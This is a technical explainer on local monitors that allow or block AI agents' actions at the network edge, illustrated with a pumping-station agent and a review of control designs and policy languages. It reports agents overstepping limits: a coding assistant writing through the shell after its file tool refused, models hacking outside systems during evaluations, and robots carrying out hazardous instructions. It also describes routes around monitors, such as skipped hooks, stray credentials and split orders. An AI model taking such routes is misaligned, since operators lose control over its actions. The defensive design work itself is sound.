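# Local monitors that block unsafe actions by autonomous agents at the network edge

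## What a local action monitor does and why it is placed on the device

A local action monitor runs on the same machine as an autonomous agent, or right beside it, and checks what the agent is about to do, then allows or blocks it. The idea comes from operating-system security of the early 1970s, but most designs that apply it to agents on robots, phones, gateways and industrial controllers date from 2026.

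Take a remote pumping station. A software agent built on a language model runs the site: it can open valves, order parts and message staff. One night the radio link to headquarters is down, the pressure in a downstream pipe is falling, and the agent proposes to open valve 3. Headquarters cannot answer, so the decision has to happen at the station or not at all. The operator has set four rules:

- R1: open only listed valves, and only within a set pressure range.
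- R2: spend at most 500 euros a day.
- R3: do nothing after the operator withdraws permission.
- R4: send no personal data to outsiders.

The request to open valve 3 is a *proposed action*, an operation the agent has requested but not yet carried out. It includes the operation's arguments, here which valve to open and how far. The *local monitor* is the component on or beside the device that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. R1 to R4 are *governance constraints*, limits that an owner, an organisation or the law sets on the agent. The agent is still able to break them, for example by opening an unlisted valve. The station sits at the *network edge*, among the devices and gateways close to where actions take effect. These often have little computing power and an unreliable link. Headquarters runs the *central authority*, the service that sets rules, grants and withdraws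 permission, and would decide on each action if there were no local monitor.

### From proposal to effect

Five steps separate the agent's request from the movement of the valve. The monitor intercepts the request before it reaches the valve controller and then rewrites it in a standard form. The rewriting matters because the same request can be written in many ways, and a rule that matches only one of them is easy to evade. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which describes a checkpoint of this kind, gives three requests to send one email that differ in the order of their fields, a stray space and an empty extra field. Once rewritten, all three become the same string of bytes and therefore have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from those bytes.

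The monitor then decides whether to allow the action by comparing the standard form with the rules and any facts they depend on, which for R1 are the valve list and the current pressure. For rules about totals, it must also calculate what the total would be after the action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the monitor suspends the call, computes the state that would result and tests it against the policy. If the agent has spent 420 euros today and proposes a gasket order for 120, the projected total is 540, so the monitor blocks the order under R2 and the recorded total stays at 420. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a formally verified checker, also counts every allowed attempt against the quota, even if the tool then fails or nobody learns the outcome. The agent can lose quota to failed attempts this way, but a lost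 confirmation from a supplier does not lead to a second, uncounted order.

The simplest monitor only allows or blocks an action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, also lets the monitor escalate an action to a person or modify it until it conforms.

The action is then carried out or refused. In Fatmi's design, the monitor signs a permit tied to the fingerprint of one request, and the component that carries out actions rejects any request without a matching permit. If the monitor refuses, the agent has to receive the refusal. *Kairos* (2026), another monitor design, points out that the agent would otherwise continue as if the action had taken effect. The last step is to record the decision. Each entry in Fatmi's record contains the request's fingerprint, the version of the rules, a digest of the system's state,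 the decision, and a hash of the previous entry, so editing an entry later breaks the chain.

### What makes the monitor trustworthy

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out requirements for such a checkpoint on computers shared by people with different security clearances. It assumed that one of those people was hostile, had legitimate access and could run any program. An agent that reads text from strangers fits that description fairly well. The report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by a program to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The mechanism must resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Later versions of the list often state separately a fourth requirement, that nothing can bypass the mechanism. The resulting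 condition, in which no action can take effect without passing the monitor, is called *complete mediation*.

For R1, "no route around" means that no port, cable or program reaches the valve controller except through the monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily three widely used coding assistants can fail to meet this kind of requirement. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refused to write outside the permitted folder, but the assistant also had a command shell. In all five runs with a live model, the assistant wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. A pumping-station agent could bypass a checked "open valve" function in the same way if it also had an unchecked command line to the controller.

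Counting the routes is tedious, and first counts can be badly wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a monitor into the kernel of an experimental operating system, originally claimed complete coverage of 123 paths from agent to system. It now withdraws that claim, after a new count found 59 paths, of which 43 pass through a check. One remedy is to put the last check at the actuator, as Fatmi's permits do, so that the controller rejects commands without a permit even if they arrive by a forgotten path. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. Overall coverage in the same tests, however, was 0.9993, meaning that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests.

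Running every time is a separate requirement from being impossible to bypass. The check on R1 has to apply to the hundredth opening in a row and to openings that a maintenance script triggers, with no exemption for trusted callers. Anderson gives the counterexample of a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system did input and output on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

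R1 is easy to keep small because it needs only a list lookup and two comparisons. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built Edge Skillguard, a guard for smart-home devices. Its rule evaluator and its check on rule changes together take about 160 lines of Python. But one also has to trust the message broker that verifies each sender, the store that holds the readings and the sensors that write to it. Protection from tampering has to cover those parts, the valve list, the pressure range and the monitor's own program, none of which the agent should be able to edit.

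The concept does not cover reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications or working hardware, all of which Anderson assumed. A pressure sensor stuck at 3 bar therefore defeats R1 even if the monitor works correctly. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* acknowledges. For example, R1 does not limit how fast a valve may open, so the monitor would allow an opening abrupt enough to send a pressure surge down the pipe.

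### Why training, sandboxes and logs are not enough

It is doubtful how far we can rely on a well-trained agent to leave unlisted valves alone, though it presumably would most of the time. Zhan and colleagues gave six configurations of openly available models stand-in tools for a door lock, and sent them requests that the recorded state of the house did not authorise. The models unlocked the door in 87% of cases with no rule, 91% with a one-line rule, and 25% with the full policy in prose and a tool for reading the state. These were mid-sized models compressed to run locally, and their individual rates under the full policy ranged from 7% to 88%, so I would not use the average to predict how a stronger model would behave. Li and colleagues object to prompt rules for reasons that do not depend on the rate. A rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the text that might override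 it, and nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to confirm that it will comply. Prompt rules meet none of Anderson's criteria.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that models in its cybersecurity evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and accessed third-party systems. In July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in its own evaluations, involving models that had kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. The company's statement, quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, says Claude compromised outside organisations' infrastructure by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Cases like these are why developers look for limits outside the model.

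A sandbox is one such limit. It confines the whole agent to certain files, programs or network addresses, and in Li and colleagues' audit host sandboxes pass all of Anderson's tests. For R1 a sandbox is too coarse. It can cut the agent off from valve 7, but permission to open valve 3 between, say, 2 and 5 bar depends on the arguments of the request and the pressure at that moment. A sandbox and a monitor work well together because the sandbox can block routes around the monitor.

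Logging comes too late to stop an irreversible action. By the time an entry shows the valve opening, the water has moved, and under R4 a message to an outsider cannot be recalled once sent. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, likewise object that filters at the end of an agent's work may act after the side effects have occurred. Logs do help an operator reconstruct an incident if the agent cannot write to them. Two of the three coding assistants that Li and colleagues tested could rewrite their own transcripts in their most permissive mode.

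The monitor makes two kinds of error. A *false block* is a permitted action that the monitor blocks, and a *miss* is a forbidden action that it allows. A monitor *fails closed* if it blocks an action when it cannot reach a decision, and *fails open* if it allows the action. *Kairos* argues that a yes-or-no monitor has to err towards either false blocks or misses, because whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. This is a real difficulty for R4, where the monitor must recognise personal data and outsiders, but hardly affects R1, where it compares numbers.

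### Headquarters, the station, or both

The monitor could in principle run at headquarters. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud, edge and personal devices, a cloud service checks each action against the permissions for the chosen device, forwards the command and returns the result. The advantage is that the rules are always current, so once the operator withdraws permission under R3, the next action fails. The disadvantage for privacy, which *Nexus* acknowledges, is that the cloud service receives the commands and their results. Every action also waits for a round trip. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which argues for running agents on local hardware, estimates that a common autonomous task takes 50 to 100 sequential actions. At an assumed 200 milliseconds per round trip, that adds 10 to 20 seconds to a task, which is tolerable when ordering gaskets but less so when responding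 to a pressure drop. On the night when the link is down, the cloud service cannot check commands, so valve 3 either stays shut or opens unchecked.

Deciding everything at the station removes that dependence. Edge Skillguard runs on a four-core mini PC, rereads the current state for each decision and takes about a millisecond. At the pumping station, the pressure, the valve list and the day's spending are all on site, and neither readings nor draft messages need to leave to be checked. The drawback is that the rules can become outdated. If the link fails at nine and the operator withdraws permission at ten, a purely local monitor continues to allow actions that R3 forbids. The same happens if an engineer finds a crack and removes valve 3 from the list at headquarters. A budget shared by several stations would also be hard to enforce, because no single monitor has the total.

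R1 requires current readings from the site and R3 requires current information from headquarters, which is a good reason to divide the work. Sharma and Shah separate governance from execution logically rather than physically, so the two can share one process or be spread across regional services and edge sites. *HearthNet* (2026), a smart-home system, shows one way to divide them. A root agent checks each request against the policy and issues a *lease*, a short-lived permission that names the device, the operation and the limits on its parameters. The software attached to each device rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired or out of scope.

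For the pumping station, it is more natural to divide decisions by risk. The local monitor would decide every valve opening, because these are urgent and the relevant facts are on site. It could allow orders up to perhaps 100 euros and hold larger ones for headquarters, since a spare pump can usually wait until morning. Messages to listed staff could go out after a local check, while messages to anyone else would wait for the link. R3 would depend on a lease, so that a station cut off from headquarters stops acting after a set time even if no withdrawal reaches it. Routine actions would keep the speed and privacy of a local decision, while held actions would be delayed but checked against current rules.

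Someone has to sort the actions by risk beforehand, and an agent could evade a threshold by splitting a 300-euro order into four of 75 euros. The local monitor would allow each one, and only the running total under R2 would stop the series at 500 euros.

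## How a proposed action is intercepted and described to the monitor

A request to open valve 3 takes a different form in each piece of software it passes through. It is a named function with arguments in the agent's software, a message on the way to the tool, a few processes and file accesses in the operating system, and a few bytes that set a position at the valve controller. An engineer can put the local monitor at any of these points. Placing it closer to the valve leaves fewer ways to bypass it, but the monitor can then learn less about what a request is for.

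### A hook in the agent's software

A hook is a point at which the agent framework, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, pauses and calls a checking function. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) builds the Open Agent Passport on such a hook. The passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. When the model requests a tool, the framework waits while the checker runs a fixed sequence of checks. The checker denies the call if the passport is inactive or does not list the requested capability, if no rule set covers that capability, if the agent's identity checks fall short of what the rule set requires, or if a rule forbids the arguments. The checker does not use a model to decide, so the same inputs always give the same result.

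The hook receives the request in its most readable form: the valve number and opening for R1, the recipient and full text of a message for R4. Passport rules can only compare values and look up items in lists, which is enough for R1 as long as the pressure comes from the sensor rather than from the agent's own arguments. Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so a series of small orders could exceed the daily total in R2. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. If a tool starts a program of its own, the hook cannot monitor what that program does. By default, a cloud service makes the decision, and the hook denies the call if the service is unavailable. A station with a bad radio link would need the variant that decides on the device.

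This depends on the framework calling the hook. Uchibeke explicitly assumes that it does and concedes that the algorithm cannot prove it. In a public contest run by Uchibeke's company, people tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under permissive rules and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest. But the strictest rules gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so the result mainly shows that the framework did call the hook.

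Agent frameworks do not always call the hook. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that commands sent along one internal path in the agent framework OpenClaw skipped the hook until a fix in version 2026.5.6. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, calls the hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The hook also catches only simple shell calls. If a checking script returns "ask", which Codex does not yet support, Codex reports an error and continues with the call, so a station monitor that tried to consult the operator this way would let the command to open the valve through.

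The hook's owner therefore has to trust the framework and everything that shares its process. For example, OpenClaw runs its plugin hooks inside the framework's process. *Governed MCP* argues against such arrangements in general, because code with the same privileges as the check can undo it.

### A gateway between agent and tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call and forwards it only if the rules allow it. Many agents now call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format, so one gateway can serve several frameworks. At the pumping station, the gateway could be a small process that runs under its own user account and has the only connection to the valve controller.

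The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, but usually not the conversation that led to them. It also misses anything the agent does without calling a tool through it, such as running a script on its own machine. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, a report on a commercial monitor, says the same of products that watch only the network. This design depends on trusting the gateway program and the network layout that leaves the agent no other route. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies to language-model agents the requirement that a monitor check every action, and a gateway that checks the agent only when it connects does not meet it.

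Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, rates interception by hooks as strong, by gateways as moderate, and by systems that only receive reports afterwards as weak. That rating reflects how closely a monitor can take part in an action, by pausing it or collecting approval. The argument in *Governed MCP* suggests that gateways are stronger than hooks, but it concerns whether the agent's process can skip the check. Skipped checks are the bigger worry at an unattended station.

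### The operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a monitor there can catch a shell command that a hook missed.

Activity at the kernel is much more fragmented than the agent's log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug, which reads files, starts a compiler and then starts a test program. Each program can start others. At the station, one logged command to open valve 3 might start a shell, then the valve program, then a helper that looks up the controller's address. Sysdig, the vendor in Help Net Security's report, counts about seven processes for each action in an agent's log, though the article does not explain how it counted them. *Agent-Warden* (2026) adds that scripts written on the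 spot and child processes that run on their own schedule may never appear in the agent's log.

A kernel monitor has to work out which events belong to one action. Zheng and colleagues follow the links between parent and child processes, look for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and match file names and commands against the response's text. In one test attack, this reduced 521 events to 37. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that defeats this method. An agent writes a scheduled job and exits, and the system's scheduler runs the job an hour later. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far outside the time window. Bao, Liu and colleagues instead label the file, and any process that later opens it inherits the label. They demonstrated this on two cases but have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing.

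Both tools record events but do not block them. Blocking is possible at the kernel level, but R1 is hard to apply there. In Modbus/TCP, a common industrial protocol, the command that sets a valve's position is a twelve-byte message, and the monitor would have to decode it to find out which valve it concerns. Purpose is even harder to determine because, as Bao and colleagues note, whether a write to the scheduler's file is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. The kernel is better suited to a coarse rule, such as letting only the gateway's process connect to the valve controller.

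Such a rule requires trusting the kernel and the list of system calls the rule covers. Ten of the 16 unchecked paths in *Governed MCP*'s recount only read data or touch nothing the rules protect, but the other six reach real resources.

### The controller at the valve

The controller receives position commands from any program and can read the pressure when each command arrives. It has no information about the day's spending or the text of a message, so it cannot apply R2 or R4. It can apply R3 only if each command comes with proof of current permission.

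Most published designs at this level are for robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states and change each low-level command as little as possible to keep the robot inside it. A valve controller could use a simpler check and refuse to open the valve when the pressure is outside 2 to 5 bar. This check requires trusting the controller's firmware, its stored valve list and the pressure sensor, but it covers forgotten electronic routes, as Fatmi's permits do. For the station, this suggests checking R1 at the controller and R2 and R4 at the gateway, with the kernel closing routes between them.

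### One standard form for differently written requests

Suppose the agent asks for the same opening twice, once as a tool call and once as a shell command:

- `{"tool": "open_valve", "valve": 3, "percent": 40}`
- `valvectl set V-03 --open 0.4`

A rule that looks for `open_valve` would miss the shell command, so both requests have to reach the rules in the same standard form. In Fatmi's design that form has seven fields, which here would read:

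| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | station agent |
| Target | valve controller |
| Operation | open |
| Resource | valve 3 |
| Parameters | opening: 40% |
| Blast radius (how far the effects reach) | one pipe section |
| Context | live operation |

To give both requests the same standard form, the converter needs a dictionary that equates `open_valve` with `set --open` and V-03 with valve 3, and it must convert 0.4 to 40%. It discards the agent's explanation of why the valve should open, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the decision. It then writes the fields in a fixed order and computes the hash, which is now the same for both requests. The decision, B(A, P, S), is permit, defer or deny, and depends on the standard form A, the rules P and the system state S. S includes the current pressure because the same request may be acceptable at 4 bar but not at 6 bar.

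In Fatmi's test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced one hash. The test program generated the variants itself, using changes such as reordered fields and "prod" for "production", so the result is evidence only about variations the designer foresaw. Shell commands are harder to convert because `sh night.sh` could open valve 3 or do almost anything else, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs have the same effect. The monitor should deny anything it cannot convert. A better design gives the agent only the valve program, with a fixed set of options, instead of a general shell.

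The converter can also treat different actions as the same. If it dropped the opening speed, a gentle opening and an abrupt one would have the same hash, so a permit for one would work for the other. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for letting agents use passwords without holding them, requires the standard form to include every field that can affect the authority being used. For messages, Wang adds facts about the destination, such as whether it is public and who owns it. R4 depends on these facts because an email address alone may not show whether the recipient is an outsider.

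### Instruction, plan and command

The monitor can also intercept a physical agent's actions at different stages. For example, the agent turns the instruction "Keep the lower town above 2 bar" into a plan (start pump 2, open valve 3 to 40%, message the engineer), and software turns the plan into low-level commands.

Refusing at the instruction stage disrupts little because nothing has moved yet. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm on three household tasks with well-known hazards, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. In 15 trials, the model never refused, attempted the harmful act every time and completed it in four. Grover then tested a check in which the model is shown the same camera images before the first movement and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions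 and none of 15 harmless ones. This evidence is narrow because it covers only three tasks with obvious hazards. The check also comes too early to catch a danger that arises only from how the agent carries out a harmless instruction.

A plan reveals more than an instruction, including steps that are dangerous only in combination, such as starting a pump while every valve downstream is shut. Qin and colleagues cite RoboGuard, a plan filter for robots, which cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. They object that it does not continue to govern the robot during execution. When the plan is checked, the pressure at the moment a valve opens is still a forecast. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that accepts, rejects or defers the instruction before planning, then tests the plan against conditions that must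 hold throughout.

At the command stage, the position and pressure are exact. *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into runtime checks, places safety filters for robots at this stage, at the boundary of the controller. But the check comes late, since pump 2 may already be running when the controller blocks the command to open valve 3. The command also no longer shows what the action is for, so a filter on joint speeds would let the arm lower a knife into the toy basket just as it would a spoon. R1 needs a check at this stage because it depends on the actual pressure, while earlier checks are useful for hazards that R1 does not describe.

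### When the pressure changes after the check

The monitor reads 4.6 bar and allows valve 3 to open. An upstream pump starts, and two seconds later the controller opens the valve when the pressure is 5.3 bar. This breaks R1 even though every component worked as designed.

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when the state an agent has checked changes before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this flaw in language-model agents that read a state in one step and act on it in the next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it within a single step, when a browser agent chooses a button and the page changes before the click lands. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only these two papers on the problem. It reports that the remedies in *Mind the Gap*, which include monitoring the state for changes and fusing tools,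 reduced such flaws from 12% to 8% of the agents' runs.

A monitor with control over the actuator can do better. Fatmi's permits bind the verdict to the exact arguments, so a permit for a 40% opening does not work for 100%, but this does not account for changes in pressure. The permits also contain a digest of the system's state, and the component that carries out actions rejects a permit whose digest no longer matches. This suits R2, because the spending total changes only when someone spends. The last digit of a pressure reading changes constantly, so a digest of the exact value would almost never match. For R1, the permit should contain the allowed pressure range instead.

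Verdicts can also expire. In Fatmi's design, a permit may have a validity window and may work only once. After the window closes, the monitor has to decide again. Fatmi writes that this avoids the ambiguity between check and use, but for a quantity like pressure it only limits how long the ambiguity lasts, and two seconds was already too long in the example above.

The remaining remedy is to check again at the actuator. The controller compares the pressure with the permitted range immediately before it moves the valve and again during the movement, since a large valve can take a minute to open. This shortens the gap between check and movement to one controller cycle. What an argument refers to can also change after the check. *Governed MCP* excludes such changes from its guarantees and describes the gap as closed only if the agent runs a single thread.

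### A second credential for the same valve

Suppose the controller also accepts a maintenance password, and a technician has left it in a configuration file that the agent can read. The agent can now send the opening command directly. The monitor receives no request, so it produces no standard form, issues no permit and records nothing. If the operator withdraws permission under R3, the monitor stops issuing permits, but the password still works. A stored login for the parts supplier would let the agent bypass R2 in the same way.

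One such credential is enough to break complete mediation, which Fatmi states as a condition on every interface that can cause an external effect. Strict checks elsewhere don't prevent this, because the agent chooses the route and may take the unchecked one without being malicious, as Gemini CLI did when it turned to the shell. Comparing the controller's log with the monitor's may reveal the unchecked route, but only after the agent has used it.

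*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents typically hold today as ambient, exportable and broadly scoped. This means that anything running in the agent's environment can reach them, anyone can copy them, and they give access to far more than the task requires.

Isolation starts with keeping the secret away from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that stores the real credential and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless if stolen. In *SUDP*, the agent makes its usual call with such a reference in place of the password, and a separate component inserts the real password after approval. Fatmi suggests issuing a credential only after a permit, and only for the permitted action. The agent must also be unable to read the monitor's own secrets, so the monitor needs at least a separate user account and preferably keys held in hardware, as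 in *Agent Authenticator*.

The controller has to reject every other credential, including factory passwords, old service accounts and the manufacturer's remote access. Password reset emails must also go to a mailbox the agent can't read, or the agent could obtain a new credential. Basic Modbus has no passwords, so any machine that can reach the controller over the network can open the valve. The isolation then has to come from the wiring or a firewall that lets only the monitor through. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a comparable restriction on the company's coding agent, which may connect to expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

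Operators will still want a way to open the valve if the monitor fails. A key switch on the control panel gives them one that the agent cannot use. An emergency password stored on the station's computer would be another credential that the agent might use to bypass the monitor.

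## Which rules a monitor can enforce and how they are written

Even a monitor that the agent cannot bypass can enforce only some rules. It must allow or block each action when the agent proposes it, based only on what has happened so far. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that this limits a monitor that can only stop a program to enforcing *safety properties*, rules whose every violation can be identified at a definite point in the sequence of actions.

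All four rules at the pumping station are safety properties. The agent breaks R1 when an unlisted valve opens, R2 when an order takes the day's total past 500 euros, R3 when it first acts after the withdrawal, and R4 when the message leaves. "Answer every complaint eventually" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited. Formally, let P be the set of permitted infinite sequences of actions. P is a safety property if every sequence x outside P has a beginning x₁…xₙ that no continuation can turn into a sequence in P.

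In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*. It can hold an action back, release it later or insert an action of its own, so it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. It loses most of this extra power if it must decide immediately and cannot undo the action afterwards.

### What a gate can enforce

A monitor enforces a rule if it is both sound and transparent. It is *sound* if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if an agent whose proposals all follow the rule has every one of them carried out unchanged. Both conditions are needed because a monitor that blocks everything is sound and complies with R1 to R4 but is useless, while one that allows everything is transparent but does not stop violations.

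*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these conditions to a gate, a monitor that decides on each action before it can have an irreversible effect. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories its memory can recognise. This memory consists of a finite set of states, some stored values such as names, and counters. The proof assumes that the gate gets exact answers to questions of fact, such as whether valve 3 is on the list, and that the rule permits at least one course of action.

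One direction of the proof is by construction. Suppose the gate's memory can recognise the permitted histories. Before each action, the gate computes the state the action would lead to and blocks the action if that state is forbidden. Blocking an action leaves the memory unchanged. The executed actions therefore never form a forbidden history, so the gate is sound. An agent that follows the rule never proposes a step into a forbidden state, so the gate never blocks it and is transparent.

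Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, there must be a forbidden endless sequence whose every beginning could still have continued in a permitted way. Suppose the agent proposes that sequence one action at a time. At each step the gate has the same information as it would have during some permitted sequence, so to be transparent it must allow the next action. It therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence and is not sound. A similar argument covers memory. A sound and transparent gate lets through exactly the permitted histories, so its memory is enough to recognise them. Ray also shows that neither random decisions nor substitute actions extend the range of enforceable rules.

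The proof assumes that blocking an action has no effect of its own. That is reasonable for R2, since an unsent order does no harm. It fails for a rule like "keep the lower town above 2 bar", which the monitor itself could break by blocking the command to open valve 3. Basin and colleagues (2013), whose work Ray cites, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A fall in pressure is an event it can only observe, so a rule about the state of the pipe needs a controller that can act, not just a monitor that blocks actions.

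### Why a gate cannot guarantee a later confirmation

Ray illustrates the limit with the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". However long the confirmation takes after the agent pays, the agent has not definitely broken the rule, because the confirmation could still arrive.

The gate cannot enforce the rule correctly by either allowing or blocking the payment. If it allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never follows. If it blocks the payment, it is not transparent, because it also stops an agent that would have confirmed a second later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then releasing both.

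Whether this solution works depends on who confirms the order. A parts supplier normally confirms an order after receiving it, so a monitor that held the order back until it was confirmed would wait forever. A more practical rule is "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This is a safety property that a gate can enforce, and it limits the possible loss to one unconfirmed payment.

### R1, R2 and R3 as a state machine

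To enforce R1 to R3, the monitor has to remember two things: whether the operator's permission is in force (*active*) and how much the agent has spent today (*spent*). The day starts with *active* = yes and *spent* = 0, and the monitor then works as follows:

- **Open valve v:** allow if *active* is yes, v is on the list and the pressure is between 2 and 5 bar.
- **Order for a euros:** allow if *active* is yes, a is not negative and *spent* + a ≤ 500, then add a to *spent*.
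- **Any other action:** allow if *active* is yes, subject to R4.
- **The operator withdraws permission:** set *active* to no.
- **A new date begins:** set *spent* to 0.

Here is a day on which the agent proposes five actions. Valve 3 is on the list.

| Time and event | Check | Verdict | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, open valve 3 at 4.1 bar | listed, within range | allow | active, 0 euros |
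| 09:30, order a filter for 300 euros | 0 + 300 ≤ 500 | allow | active, 300 euros |
| 11:00, order a motor for 250 euros | 300 + 250 > 500 | block (R2) | active, 300 euros |
| 11:05, order a bearing for 180 euros | 300 + 180 ≤ 500 | allow | active, 480 euros |
| 14:00, operator withdraws permission | | | inactive, 480 euros |
| 15:00, open valve 3 at 4.1 bar | permission withdrawn | block (R3) | inactive, 480 euros |

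The request at 15:00 is identical to the one at 08:00, including the pressure, but the monitor gives the opposite answer because it has recorded the withdrawal. The date must come from a clock the agent cannot set, since an agent that could move the date forward could spend another 500 euros. Ray also assumes a trusted clock that attaches the day to each payment.

### Why a spending limit needs memory

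A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot enforce R2 both soundly and transparently. Suppose the agent proposes an order for 200 euros. R2 permits the order if the agent has spent nothing today and forbids it if the agent has already spent 400 euros. The request is the same in both cases, so the monitor must give the same answer. Allowing the order is unsound in the second case, and blocking it is not transparent in the first. A cleverer check of the request would not help, because the request does not include the amount already spent.

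*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system, ACP, that checks an agent's identity, its signed permission and then a risk score. The score combines fixed properties of the request with the agent's recent actions, and ACP uses it to approve the request, escalate it to a person or deny it. In Fernandez's own test, an agent made 500 financial requests, each acceptable by itself. A version of the engine with the same scoring but no record of past actions approved all 500. ACP approved two, began to escalate after three actions and denied requests after 11.

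Without memory, the engine could hardly avoid giving the same answer to the same kind of request 500 times. The test therefore confirms the logic but shows little about how well ACP's thresholds suit real work. If the 500 transfers had been a legitimate payroll run, ACP would still have stopped nearly all of them. R2 needs only a sum of euros, which is simpler than a risk score.

A rule that relies on a counter must specify what the counter covers. In an earlier version of ACP, an agent that did many harmless things in one context raised its risk score in unrelated ones, and the engine denied requests that it should have approved. Fernandez fixed this by counting separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. In a later test with several agents on one resource, each agent got its own two approvals, so N agents got 2N. Separate counters for each agent would be wrong for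 R2 if the operator means 500 euros for the whole station, because three agents could spend 1,500.

### One rule each in Cedar, Rego and AgentSpec

Engineers could write the state machine as ordinary program code, but a policy language separates the rules from the code, so people can read, compare and replace the rules without changing the rest of the monitor.

Cedar is a language for deciding who may do what to which resource. R1 could look like this, with the pressure in tenths of a bar so that it is a whole number:

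```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"station",
  action == Action::"openValve",
  resource
) when {
  resource.listed &&
  context.pressure >= 20 && context.pressure <= 50
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. A schema lists every type, attribute and action that the rules may mention, and a validator rejects any rule that uses anything else. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, supplied with Cedar, that translates rules into logical formulas for a solver. For the part of the language that the tool supports, it can decide whether two rule sets permit exactly the same requests, or whether every request that one permits is also permitted by the other. If the answer is no, it produces a request on which they differ. Before sending out a revised R1, headquarters could use this tool to prove that the new version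 permits no valve opening that the old one blocked.

Cedar decides on one request at a time, so R2 works only if another component supplies the day's total in the context. Any proof then assumes that total is correct. Vatsa and colleagues' own system has these limits. It checks whether a rule is at all plausible before a person reviews it, but for a rate limit it confirms only that the rule mentions the right counter and threshold.

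Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. A first attempt at R2 might be:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "order"
  input.spent_today + input.amount <= 500
}
```

Rego can calculate with nested data of almost any shape, which suits rules that draw on orders, price lists and staff records at once. It too relies on something else to keep the total, and Fernandez counts Open Policy Agent among the engines that evaluate each request in isolation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, point out that without the first line, a request that matches no rule gets the answer "undefined" instead of "false", and some callers treat "undefined" as permission.

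They check their Rego rules by compiling them, running a style checker and trying examples that should pass or fail. Such tests cover only the examples somebody thought of. The rule above passes any test with ordinary orders, but it also allows an order for minus 200 euros. A monitor that added this to the total would give the agent 200 euros of extra budget, so the state machine excludes negative amounts.

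AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) is a language made for AI agents. A rule names the action that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One for the station could require the operator's approval for orders from new suppliers:

```
rule @new_supplier
trigger place_order
check !approved_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

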